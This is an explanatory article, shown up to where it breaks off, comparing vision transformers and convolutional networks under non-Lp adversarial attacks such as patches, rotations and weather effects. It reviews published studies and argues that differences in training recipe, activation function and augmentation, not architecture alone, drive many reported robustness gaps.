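# Vision transformers versus convolutional networks under non-Lp adversarial attacks

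## What is being compared, and what is a non-Lp attack?

Vision transformers (ViTs) and convolutional networks (CNNs) are the two main families of image classifier. An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. CNNs go back to the 1980s and dominated the field after 2012, and ViTs arrived in 2020. Researchers usually train and compare both on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs.

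Vision transformers and convolutional networks are both vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Such an attack deliberately alters an image so that the classifier returns a different label, although a person still sees the same object. Much of the research concerns very small changes to every pixel, whose size is limited by an Lp norm. Real attackers have no reason to respect that limit. They can use non-Lp attacks, such as putting a sticker on a road sign, rotating the image or hiding part of it. Which type of model is more robust to these attacks depends on the attack and on how each model was trained.

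### One image through a ViT

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts a 224×224 colour image into a 14×14 grid of 196 input patches, each 16×16 pixels. Each patch holds 16·16·3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token. The network then adds a learned vector, the position embedding, to each token to encode the patch's place in the grid. Without it, attention would treat the patches as an unordered set. One extra token, the class token, contains nothing from the image at the start and brings the total to 197.

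The tokens pass through a stack of identical blocks, 12 of them in the ViT-Base model. In each block, self-attention moves information between tokens, and a small two-layer network (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then processes every token separately. For self-attention the block computes three vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value, and stacks them into matrices Q, K and V:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

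The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key, which here gives a 197×197 table of scores. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query vector (64 in ViT-Base), because they suspected that large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient. The softmax turns each row of scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights, exp(sᵢ)/Σexp(sⱼ), that add up to one. A token's new content is the average of all the value vectors under those weights, so a single layer can pass information between any two patches, however far apart. Because the weights add up to one, putting more weight on one token leaves less for the rest.

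ViT-Base runs twelve of these computations, called heads, in parallel in every block. After the last block, a final layer uses only the class token to compute 1,000 scores, one per label, and the model outputs the label with the highest score.

### The same image through a CNN

The standard CNN in this literature is the ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its first layer slides 64 filters, each a 7×7 grid of weights, across the image in steps of two pixels. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, producing one map of 112×112 values per filter. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and halves the maps to 56×56. Later stages, mostly with 3×3 filters, shrink them to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. Average pooling then reduces each map to a single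 number, and a last layer turns these numbers into the 1,000 scores.

In a CNN, the part of the image that can influence a given value, called its receptive field, grows step by step. In a ResNet it is 7 pixels wide after the first layer, 11 after the pooling step and 19 after the next 3×3 filter. The network combines information from distant corners of the image only in its deep layers. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so an object that moves produces much the same response in a new place. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a ViT has little of this structure built in and must learn nearly all spatial relations from data. The contrast is less sharp in trained models, where they found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image while others attend mainly to nearby regions, much like a filter.

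### The models that recur

- ResNet adds the input of each small group of layers back to the group's output, F(x) + x, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, is the usual baseline.
- BiT is a family of large ResNets by Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*. The suffix gives the pretraining data: ImageNet for BiT-S, ImageNet-21k with 14 million images for BiT-M, and Google's in-house JFT-300M with 300 million for BiT-L.
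- DeiT, by Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, keeps the ViT architecture but needs only ImageNet for training. DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters, is the counterpart of ResNet-50. Some versions also learn from the outputs of a CNN.
- Swin, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, starts from 4×4 patches and computes attention only inside windows of 7×7 tokens. The windows shift from one layer to the next, and neighbouring tokens merge with depth, so that the map sizes match a ResNet's.
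- ConvNeXt is a CNN without any attention, which Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, reached by changing a ResNet step by step towards Swin's design, with larger 7×7 filters and a first layer that cuts the image into 4×4 patches.
- MLP-Mixer, by Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, uses neither convolution nor attention, only MLPs that work in turn within patches and across them.
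- Hybrids contain both kinds of layer. LeViT, by Graham, El-Nouby and colleagues (2021), in *LeViT*, is a hybrid built for speed, and CoAtNet places convolution stages before attention stages.

### Attacks inside an Lp ball

A general definition helps to keep the attacks apart. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, describe a threat model as a set N(x), which contains every image the attacker may substitute for the original x. For a classifier f, a true label y and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong the answer is, the attacker looks for

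$$\max_{x'\in N(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)$$

For an Lp attack, N(x) is a ball around the original image:

$$N(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\},\qquad \|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest single change. The choice affects which changes count as small. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. Shifting every value by one grey level produces a change of 1 in L∞, 388 in L2 and 150,528 in L1. Turning one black 16×16 square white produces a change of 255 in L∞, about 7,067 in L2 and 195,840 in L1. An L∞ limit of a few grey levels allows the first change and rules out the second, whereas in L1 the two are of similar size.

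The usual way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves all pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and, if the result has left the ball, moves it back to the nearest point inside. Then the attacker repeats the step from there. For L∞ one step reads

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{N(x)}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(f(x_t),y)\big)$$

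where α is the step size and Π is the move back into the ball. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, allowed a change of one grey level and took eight steps of an eighth of a level each, just enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge.

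PGD in this form is a white-box attack because it needs the model's gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to them and must use the model's outputs, or build the attack on another model, from which it may not transfer. PGD can also miss adversarial images that exist in the ball, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

### Attacks with other limits

Non-Lp attacks replace the ball with some other set, and the simplest way to sort them is by what the attacker may change.

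In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one small region in any way, however conspicuous, but must leave the rest of the image alone. This adversarial patch is unrelated to the input patches of a ViT, though the two may overlap on the image. An occluding mask also covers part of the image, but it is plain, and the attacker chooses mainly its position or shape.

A spatial attack moves pixels without changing their colours. Bhojanapalli and colleagues combined nine horizontal shifts and nine vertical ones, up to 16 pixels either way, with 31 rotations between −30° and 30°, giving 2,511 versions of each image. The attack succeeds if the model gets any of them wrong. The search is exhaustive and needs no gradients. Warping attacks are more flexible. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes an elastic attack in which every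 pixel takes its colour from a slightly displaced point in the original. Smoothing keeps neighbouring displacements similar, so the picture bends without breaking up.

Colour and weather-like attacks change the look of the whole image through a limited set of controls. A recolouring attack shifts the colours. Kang and colleagues' ImageNet-UA test suite includes several attacks of this type. In these, the attacker tunes the parameters of a program that draws fog, the intensity and direction of snowflakes, or the orientation of a striped noise pattern.

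An altered image counts as an attack only if the object is still recognisable. A small Lp ball mostly ensures this, but a fog generator does not, so the experimenter has to judge where to set the limit. Kang and colleagues stopped increasing the strength once the images confused people, or once even a model trained against the attack fell below 25% accuracy.

All these attacks are worst cases, in which somebody searches for the version that defeats a particular model. Common corruptions involve no search. ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark, applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities each, and every model faces the same corrupted images from these 75 combinations. Results in the two settings can differ greatly. A model that failed on 25 of the 2,511 shifts and rotations of every image would be 99% accurate under random shifts and rotations, but its accuracy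 under the grid search would be zero. Kang and colleagues found a similar difference with snow. Randomly placed flakes barely affected the classifiers, but light snow optimised against the model did more damage than heavy random snow. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of robustness to worst-case fog.

### Where the boundary blurs

The line between Lp and non-Lp attacks is partly a matter of convention. A patch attack resembles an L0 attack, in which the attacker may change a fixed number of pixels by any amount. A 16×16 patch covers 256 pixels, about 0.5% of a 224×224 image. An L0 attacker with the same limit could change any 256 pixels, so every patch attack of that size is also a valid L0 attack. It is a separate problem because the patch attacker's pixels must be next to each other.

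Some non-Lp attacks also use norms. The elastic attack limits how far any pixel can move, which is an L∞ bound on displacement rather than colour. Another attack by Kang and colleagues runs PGD in an L∞ ball of JPEG coefficients, the numbers that describe a compressed image by its frequencies. Both count as non-Lp attacks here because neither uses a norm to limit the change in pixel values.

The word "unseen" (or "unforeseen") causes more confusion. It describes any kind of attack that was not used in training, which can include Lp attacks. Kang and colleagues average six attacks into one score for unforeseen robustness, and one of the six is L1. Dai and colleagues note that other papers count Lp attacks with a larger budget than the one used in training. Dai and colleagues' own formal definition is stricter, because it requires the new threat model to contain all of the old one and more.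 By that standard, a pure rotation attack on a model trained against L∞ changes is neither foreseen nor unforeseen. Readers therefore need to know which attacks went into an average over "unseen attacks" before they can learn much from it about non-Lp attacks.

### How the studies keep score

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The fooling rate, which some papers call attack success rate, is the share of the initially correct images that the attack turns wrong. They can rank two models in opposite order. Suppose two models face the same 1,000 images:

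| | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Robust accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 600 | 60% | 25% |
| Model B | 700 | 560 | 56% | 20% |

Model A has higher robust accuracy than model B but also a higher fooling rate, because it started with more correct answers and lost a larger share of them. So when a ViT and a CNN differ in clean accuracy, the choice of measure can determine which one looks more robust.

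For common corruptions many papers give the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption c, one adds up the model's error rates E over the five severities s, divides by the same sum for a reference model, usually the 2012 CNN AlexNet, and then averages over all C corruptions:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_s E^{\text{model}}_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

Suppose model A averages 40% error on noise, where the reference has 80%, and 45% on fog, where the reference has 60%. The ratios are 0.50 and 0.75, so the mCE over these two corruptions is 62.5%. A lower mCE is better. It is an average of ratios, not an error rate, so it can exceed 100%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report plain accuracy averaged over the 75 combinations, which can't be compared directly with an mCE.

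### Adversarial training and the training recipe

The main defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks each batch of images using the model's current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images. Each step needs new attacks because the old ones no longer fit the changed model. With eight PGD steps per update, training takes roughly nine times the usual computation. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Kang and colleagues measured 86.7% accuracy for a normally trained ResNet-50, 79.8% after training against L∞ changes of up to 8 grey levels, and 70.8% after training against changes of up to 32. The trainer has to choose an attack in advance, so robustness to unseen attacks is a separate question.

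Ordinary training varies too, and ViTs brought a new training recipe with them. Five parts of it matter later:

- RandAugment picks a few operations at random for each training image, such as a rotation, a shear or a change of contrast.
- MixUp blends two images, and their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area.
- AdamW is an optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. It adapts the step size to each weight and shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step.
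- GELU is an activation function, the simple non-linear operation between layers. It is a smoother version of ReLU, the usual choice in CNNs, which sets negative values to zero.

Some of these parts resemble attacks. RandAugment includes mild rotations and colour shifts, and CutMix pastes in a rectangle from another image, so training with them exposes a model to something like a weak spatial or patch attack. These parts also have a large effect on clean accuracy. DeiT-B reaches 81.8% on ImageNet with the full recipe. Touvron and colleagues measured 79.6% without RandAugment, 75.8% without MixUp and CutMix, and 74.5% with SGD in place of AdamW as the optimiser.

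CNNs also benefit from this kind of training. While developing ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues raised an unchanged ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% by using a recipe close to DeiT's and training for 300 epochs instead of 90. Later in the redesign, replacing ReLU with GELU did not change clean accuracy. A comparison of a DeiT with a ResNet trained on its 2015 recipe therefore tests differences in training as well as architecture. In their review of transformer failures, *In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) attribute early claims of ViT robustness to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller CNNs.

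## Why is a plain ranking not a verdict on architecture?

Several groups compared the two families in 2021, soon after ViTs appeared, and most concluded that ViTs were more robust. They mainly used Lp attacks and trained models published by other teams. Those models differed in much more than architecture, so ranking them can't show whether attention or convolution caused the difference in robustness.

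### The first claims for ViTs

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked public models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD. They limited the L∞ perturbation to 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one grey level. A small ViT, ViT-S/16, was 48.1% accurate under attack, and a CNN closely related to ResNet-50 was 13.2% accurate. Both were 77.6% accurate on clean images. But the ViT had 49 million parameters to the CNN's 25 million, and it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while the CNN was trained only on ImageNet.

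Other results in the same tests don't match the division between the two families. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, scored 34.5%, while Swin-S, which does, scored 7.9%. Training also affected the scores. The usual ViT-B/16 scored 39.8%, but a ViT-B/16 trained without extra data and with a different optimisation method (sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work after small changes) scored 59.8%. These two versions of one architecture differ by 20 points, while the usual ViT-B/16 led the ResNet by 27.

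The choice of attack could also reverse the ranking. Swin-S was more accurate than the ResNet under 40 steps of PGD (40.0% vs. 28.2%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (7.9% vs. 13.2%). PGD gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so Swin-S may have led under PGD only because PGD was less effective at finding adversarial examples for it.

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) covered L0, L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and also concluded that ViTs and hybrids are more robust than CNNs. Its detailed results are more mixed. With an L∞ limit of one grey level, ViT-S/16 resisted PGD best, but the ResNets did better than ViT-B/16. The ResNets also beat both these ViTs under FGSM, which takes one large gradient step instead of many small ones. The L0 attack fooled every model on every image, so the researchers had to judge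 robustness to it by how large and how visible the changes were. All the plain ViTs but none of the CNNs were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues made a broader and more careful claim, that with enough pretraining data, ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets on a wide range of tests. Both families included versions pretrained on the same three datasets, which removes one large difference, although the models still came from two separate projects with several researchers in common. Even so, the ranking under L∞ attacks depended on the pretraining data and the attack. Among models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ResNets resisted FGSM better and ViTs resisted PGD better. With ImageNet alone, ViTs appeared more robust than ResNets of equivalent size, especially under PGD.

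Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, also favoured ViTs, but conceded that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors". One of those factors, clean accuracy, distorts some of their figures because they counted every misclassified image as a successful attack, even if the model had already got it wrong. Against PGD with a limit of a tenth of a grey level, they reported a 44.9% success rate on a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet and 35.8% on a ResNet-50, which makes the ViT look weaker. But the ViT had misclassified 20.8% of the images before the attack, and the ResNet only 7.0%. Among images that each model had originally classified correctly, the attack fooled the ViT on about 30% and the ResNet on about 31%.

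### What differed besides architecture

Within months, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these comparisons set ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against ViT-B, with about 86 million. The models also differed in pretraining data, training length and augmentation.

Choosing a smaller ViT solves only the first problem. DeiT-S is close to ResNet-50 in size and also needs only ImageNet, but with their usual recipes the two still differ in all of these ways:

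| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | cut tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90 | smooth (cosine) decline |
| Training length | about 100 epochs | 300 epochs |
| Strong augmentation | none | RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and others |
| Activation | ReLU | GELU |
| Normalisation | batch normalisation | layer normalisation |

Activation and normalisation are not specific to attention or convolution, although they could count as part of the architecture because they are layers of the network. A designer can change both without turning a CNN into a ViT. ConvNeXt, for example, is a CNN that uses GELU and layer normalisation.

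Input resolution matters for attacks of a fixed size. A 384×384 image has almost three times as many pixels as a 224×224 image, so the same L∞ limit lets the attacker change more values. But a 16×16 adversarial patch covers only 0.17% of the larger image, compared with 0.5% of the smaller one. Aldahdooh and colleagues left one of the hybrids they tested out of several comparisons because it took 384-pixel images.

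Model size is hard to define. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) argued in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* that parameter count is a poor measure of what a model can do. ViT-L has a little over 300 million parameters with either 16×16 or 32×32 input patches, but it needs about 61 billion operations per image with the smaller patches and about 15 billion with the larger ones. The largest BiT has 936 million parameters and is less accurate on clean images than ConvNeXt-B, which has 88 million. Pinto and colleagues also tried two complexity measures computed from the weights, but neither ranked models sensibly across families.

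### One recipe for both, or the best recipe for each

The most direct remedy is a matched comparison. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with exactly the same settings as DeiT-S and the smaller DeiT-tiny. The larger pair had similar clean accuracy, at 78.79% for ResNet-50 and 79.85% for DeiT-S. The smaller pair was less closely matched, with ResNet-18 reaching 69.39% with 12 million parameters and DeiT-tiny 72.18% with 5 million. To reduce the effect of clean accuracy, Gu and colleagues attacked only images that both models in a pair classified correctly.

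Giving both families the same training recipe only partly rules out training as an explanation for their ranking, because the recipe can suit one family and handicap the other. DeiT does much worse with SGD than with AdamW, but Bai and colleagues found that ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.4% when they replaced SGD with AdamW. They attribute the ViT's better results with AdamW to its attention layers, whose gradients vary greatly in size, so it helps to adapt the step for each weight. A handicap on clean images need not carry over to attacks, though. DeiT's augmentation made Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 much more robust to one kind of patch attack.

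Bai and colleagues' main comparison was a compromise. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S for 100 epochs and dropped three regularisation methods from DeiT's recipe, because they expected the full set to be too much for a short run. ResNet-50 reached 76.9% clean accuracy and DeiT-S 76.8%. In their own 300-epoch run, DeiT-S reached 79.9% but ResNet-50 only 78.1%, so to match clean accuracy again they had to use ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S. With these models, they could match size or accuracy under the long recipe, but not both.

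Pinto and colleagues criticised the shortened recipe because it makes DeiT underperform, while Shao and colleagues defended the opposite policy of comparing models as their designers tuned them. That policy suits an engineer choosing a finished model, but it can't isolate the effect of architecture, since one family may win because its designers found better augmentation or did more tuning.

Pinto and colleagues applied this policy to more modern CNNs. They compared public versions of BiT, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, and found no clear winner. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the base-size models scored 62.5% (ConvNeXt), 59.6% (Swin) and 43.2% (ViT), so Swin was much closer to the CNN than to the other transformer. At the next size up, all three scored within about three points of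 each other. ViT-L/16 was clearly best at recognising objects whose texture came from another class, but Swin did slightly worse than ConvNeXt on the same test.

They also tested the idea that attention makes a model use more of the image. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to give the right label, and fine-tuned each model on these pairs. Every model kept at least 95% accuracy when they replaced the photograph with a random one, but fell to between 48% and 53%, roughly chance, when they replaced the digit instead. All the models had learned to rely on the easy digit rather than the photograph, although a ViT can compare the two halves in its first layer.

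None of this involved an adversarial attack, so the draw doesn't extend to patches or rotations. But it is evidence that attention alone doesn't explain a ViT's lead over an old ResNet, because a CNN with a newer design can close the same kind of gap.

Even the way test images are prepared can favour one architecture. In their main tests, Pinto and colleagues resized and cropped images the same way for all models, for fairness. When they switched to the procedure recommended for each model, without retraining, the largest BiT rose from 78.16% to 84.49% on clean ImageNet, while the ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin models barely changed. The smallest BiT rose from 10.97% to 26.89% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and overtook ViT-B/16.

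### One ingredient that closed an L∞ gap

Bai and colleagues provide the clearest example of a gap between transformers and convolutional networks that was caused by a single factor. Their example involves an Lp attack, so it doesn't settle anything about non-Lp attacks, but a single factor could cause a gap under any attack.

After ordinary training, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8% under AutoAttack with the same 0.001 limit that Shao and colleagues had used. The ViT led by about 4 points, compared with 35 in Shao and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different models and test images, so matching may not explain the whole reduction. At a limit of four grey levels, both models fell to zero.

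Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially against changes of up to four grey levels, using a single attack step per update to save computation. This worked for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S with its usual augmentation reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack, apparently because images that were both heavily augmented and attacked were too hard to learn from. When the researchers strengthened the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S reached about 44%.

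The ViT now seemed clearly better, with 35.50% under AutoAttack against 26.41% for ResNet-50. To find out why, Bai and colleagues exchanged parts of the recipes:

- DeiT-S with the CNN recipe trained stably but lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points under 100 steps of PGD.
- ResNet-50 with AdamW collapsed.
- ResNet-50 with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix trained very unstably and sometimes collapsed.
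- ResNet-50 with GELU in place of ReLU drew level with DeiT-S.

| Adversarially trained model | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S, GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The two functions are

$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z),\qquad \text{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$$

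where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They look alike, but the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while that of GELU changes smoothly. Adversarial training relies on gradients twice, to construct the attack and to update the weights. When slopes jump, the gradient at one image can be a poor guide to the loss at a slightly altered one. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to this difference, in line with earlier research on smooth activations.

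The final AutoAttack scores differ by 0.01 points, or five of the 50,000 validation images. That near-tie is partly luck, since better tuning could raise either score. ResNet-50's 9.1-point gain from GELU matters more, because it is as large as DeiT-S's entire lead and involves no attention. The result doesn't show that the architectures are equally robust under identical training, because ResNet-50 still used SGD without strong augmentation, while DeiT-S used AdamW with it. It also doesn't show how much GELU contributes to DeiT-S's robustness, which would require testing DeiT-S with ReLU.

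Bai and colleagues found the cause of the gap between the two models only by changing the activation separately from the optimiser and the augmentation. Exchanging the full training recipes had made both models do worse, and that result alone could have wrongly suggested that the gap was built into the architectures.

### Normalisation and adversarial patches

The same problem arises with a non-Lp attack in a smaller experiment, which Gu and colleagues report in an appendix. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 images in ten classes, and attacked it with a single adversarial patch. They varied two techniques, weight standardisation and group normalisation. Weight standardisation rescales each filter's weights to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Group normalisation rescales the network's internal values within groups of channels, one image at a time, whereas batch normalisation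 uses statistics from many images.

The fooling rate was 51.3% with weight standardisation alone and 71.1% with both techniques. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 93.6% to 93.8%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the difference. Gu and colleagues also varied input size, which had little effect.

BiT uses both techniques, and standard ViTs and DeiTs use neither. Comparing BiT with a ViT under patch attack could therefore make CNNs in general look weaker than they are. This concern applies to the widely cited comparison by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, whose ResNets came from the BiT team, although the size of the effect there is unknown. The experiment used ResNet-18 on tiny images, so it shows only that normalisation can matter this much, not that it does for a large network on ImageNet.

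### Taking the architectures apart

Researchers can also test parts of the architecture by swapping one component at a time. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) kept DeiT's 300-epoch training recipe fixed and gave ResNets several features of ViTs: a first layer that cuts the image into patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. The resulting network, still without attention, slightly outperformed DeiT-S on common corruptions. Two of these researchers had worked on the 2021 study, which attributed the ViT's advantage on corruptions to "self-attention-like architectures". Wang and colleagues objected that a transformer block combines several design choices, of which attention is only one.

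If a CNN without attention matches a ViT, attention is not necessary for that level of robustness. It may still help the ViT, which could reach the same level in a different way. The effect of swapping one component also depends on the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues removed all but the first activation in each block of one ResNet variant, and clean accuracy rose from 80.0% to 80.7%. The same change in a variant with a different order of layers cut it from 79.7% to 67.8%. A swap also rarely changes only one thing. Larger input patches reduced the amount of computation, so the researchers added blocks elsewhere to compensate.

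Researchers can also add convolution to a ViT and see whether its robustness falls. Shao and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 with a hybrid that takes its input from a ResNet. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 39.8% to 27.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%. They concluded that the convolutional layers pick up fine detail that helps on clean images but is easy to attack. In another hybrid family, ten more transformer blocks raised robust accuracy from 12.9% to 20.8% but almost tripled the number of parameters. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since ViT-S/16 was more robust than the larger ViT-B/16, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. Adding convolution also changes the input to the attention layers, so a hybrid's score can't be divided neatly between its convolutional and transformer parts.

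Distillation tries to transfer behaviour between models without changing their architectures, by training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Bai and colleagues did this in both directions between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. On common corruptions, the ResNet student stayed well behind its DeiT teacher, while the DeiT student overtook its ResNet teacher. A robust ResNet student would have shown that the ResNet architecture can support robustness. The failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the student learns to copy the teacher's answers on training images, and two models can agree on those but behave differently on corrupted or attacked ones.

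The last approach is to gather many existing models and use regression to estimate how robustness varies with architecture, size, data and training. This covers far more designs than any laboratory could train for one study, but it is limited to the combinations that people chose to train. If nearly all the ViTs in a sample had strong augmentation and few of the CNNs did, regression could not reliably separate the effect of attention from that of augmentation until someone trained the missing combinations.

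## Which family do adversarial patches break more easily?

Three studies from 2021 and 2022 attacked nearly the same pair of models, DeiT-S and ResNet-50, with adversarial patches, and their results seem to conflict. Bai and colleagues found DeiT-S far more robust, then trained a ResNet-50 that was slightly more robust still. Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-S twice as often as ResNet-50. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also found DeiT-S weaker in *Patch-Fool*, but could reverse the order by changing fewer pixels or changing them less. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the attacker knows, how much of the image the patches cover and how the models were trained.

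### Large textured patches

Bai and colleagues used the Texture Patch Attack, which Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues introduced in *PatchAttack* (2020). This black-box attack relies on the attacked model's output scores. Yang and colleagues first built a dictionary of 30 texture images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, using the internal activations of an older CNN, VGG19. During the attack, a program chooses a texture, a crop from it and a position on the image. The program learns by trial and error, with a reward that grows as the attacked model's score for the correct label falls. If one patch is not enough, the program adds another.

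Yang and colleagues cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3% using up to four patches, each covering 4% of the image, and 1,137 queries on average. Bai and colleagues ran a milder test with four patches that together covered at most 10% of the image. Accuracy fell from about 77% on clean images to 19.7% for their ResNet-50 and 47.7% for DeiT-S.

Bai and colleagues suspected that augmentation caused this 28-point gap. DeiT-S had trained with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, and ResNet-50 with none of them. A model trained with CutMix has already met objects with a piece of another image on top. To test the idea, they retrained ResNet-50 with different combinations of the three:

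| Model | Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix and MixUp | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix and RandAugment | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S | all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

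CutMix alone added 29.4 points, slightly more than the whole gap, and barely changed clean accuracy. The gains are not additive, since MixUp helped on its own but removed 9.3 points when added to CutMix. When the attacker could place ten patches instead of four, ResNet-50 with CutMix and RandAugment kept 34.5% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 28.9%.

The best ResNet-50 has a small unfair advantage, because Bai and colleagues tried many augmentations for ResNet-50 and only one set for DeiT-S. When both models are trained with all three augmentations, they are within a point of each other, though their optimisers still differ. The experiment also doesn't show how much CutMix contributes to DeiT-S's robustness. Measuring that would require attacking a DeiT-S trained without CutMix, and DeiT-S overfits badly without strong augmentation.

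The textures may also have favoured the transformer, since they come from a CNN and Yang and colleagues tested them only on other CNNs. If they do work less well against transformers, ResNet-50 with CutMix matched DeiT-S despite facing a stronger attack.

### One small patch and full access

Gu and colleagues used a white-box attack that could change only one 16×16 square, about 0.5% of the image, aligned with one of the ViT's input patches. They considered black-box attacks too weak at this size. They trained both families with DeiT's recipe, including CutMix, and attacked only images that both models classified correctly.

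The attack fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of these images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. It also fooled DeiT-tiny more often than ResNet-18, although DeiT-tiny was more accurate on clean images. The DeiTs were also easier to fool when the attack had to produce a specific wrong label, and when the patch had to be less visible. Moving the square off the ViT's grid lowered the fooling rate for DeiT-S, but only to 47.9%.

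CutMix can't explain this gap, because both families were trained with it. If DeiT's training recipe handicapped the ResNets, they did better despite it.

Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, ran a similar white-box attack on public models. They divided each image into 16×16 blocks, picked the block where the loss had the largest gradient, and changed its pixels without limit. Accuracy under attack was 13.6% for the ViT, 17.3% for DeiT, 19.9% for ResNet-50 and 49.5% for ResNet-101. It was 26.9% for MLP-Mixer, which splits its input into patches but has no attention.

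Joshi and colleagues reported that ResNets outperform transformers by up to about 30 points, but that figure depends on ResNet-101. They used only 300 images, so the difference between DeiT and ResNet-50 is about eight images. Their results agree in direction with those of Gu and colleagues but add little about how a transformer compares with a ResNet of similar size.

### An attack built around attention

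Fu and colleagues designed Patch-Fool specifically for ViTs. It first picks the input patch to attack, then optimises that patch's pixels.

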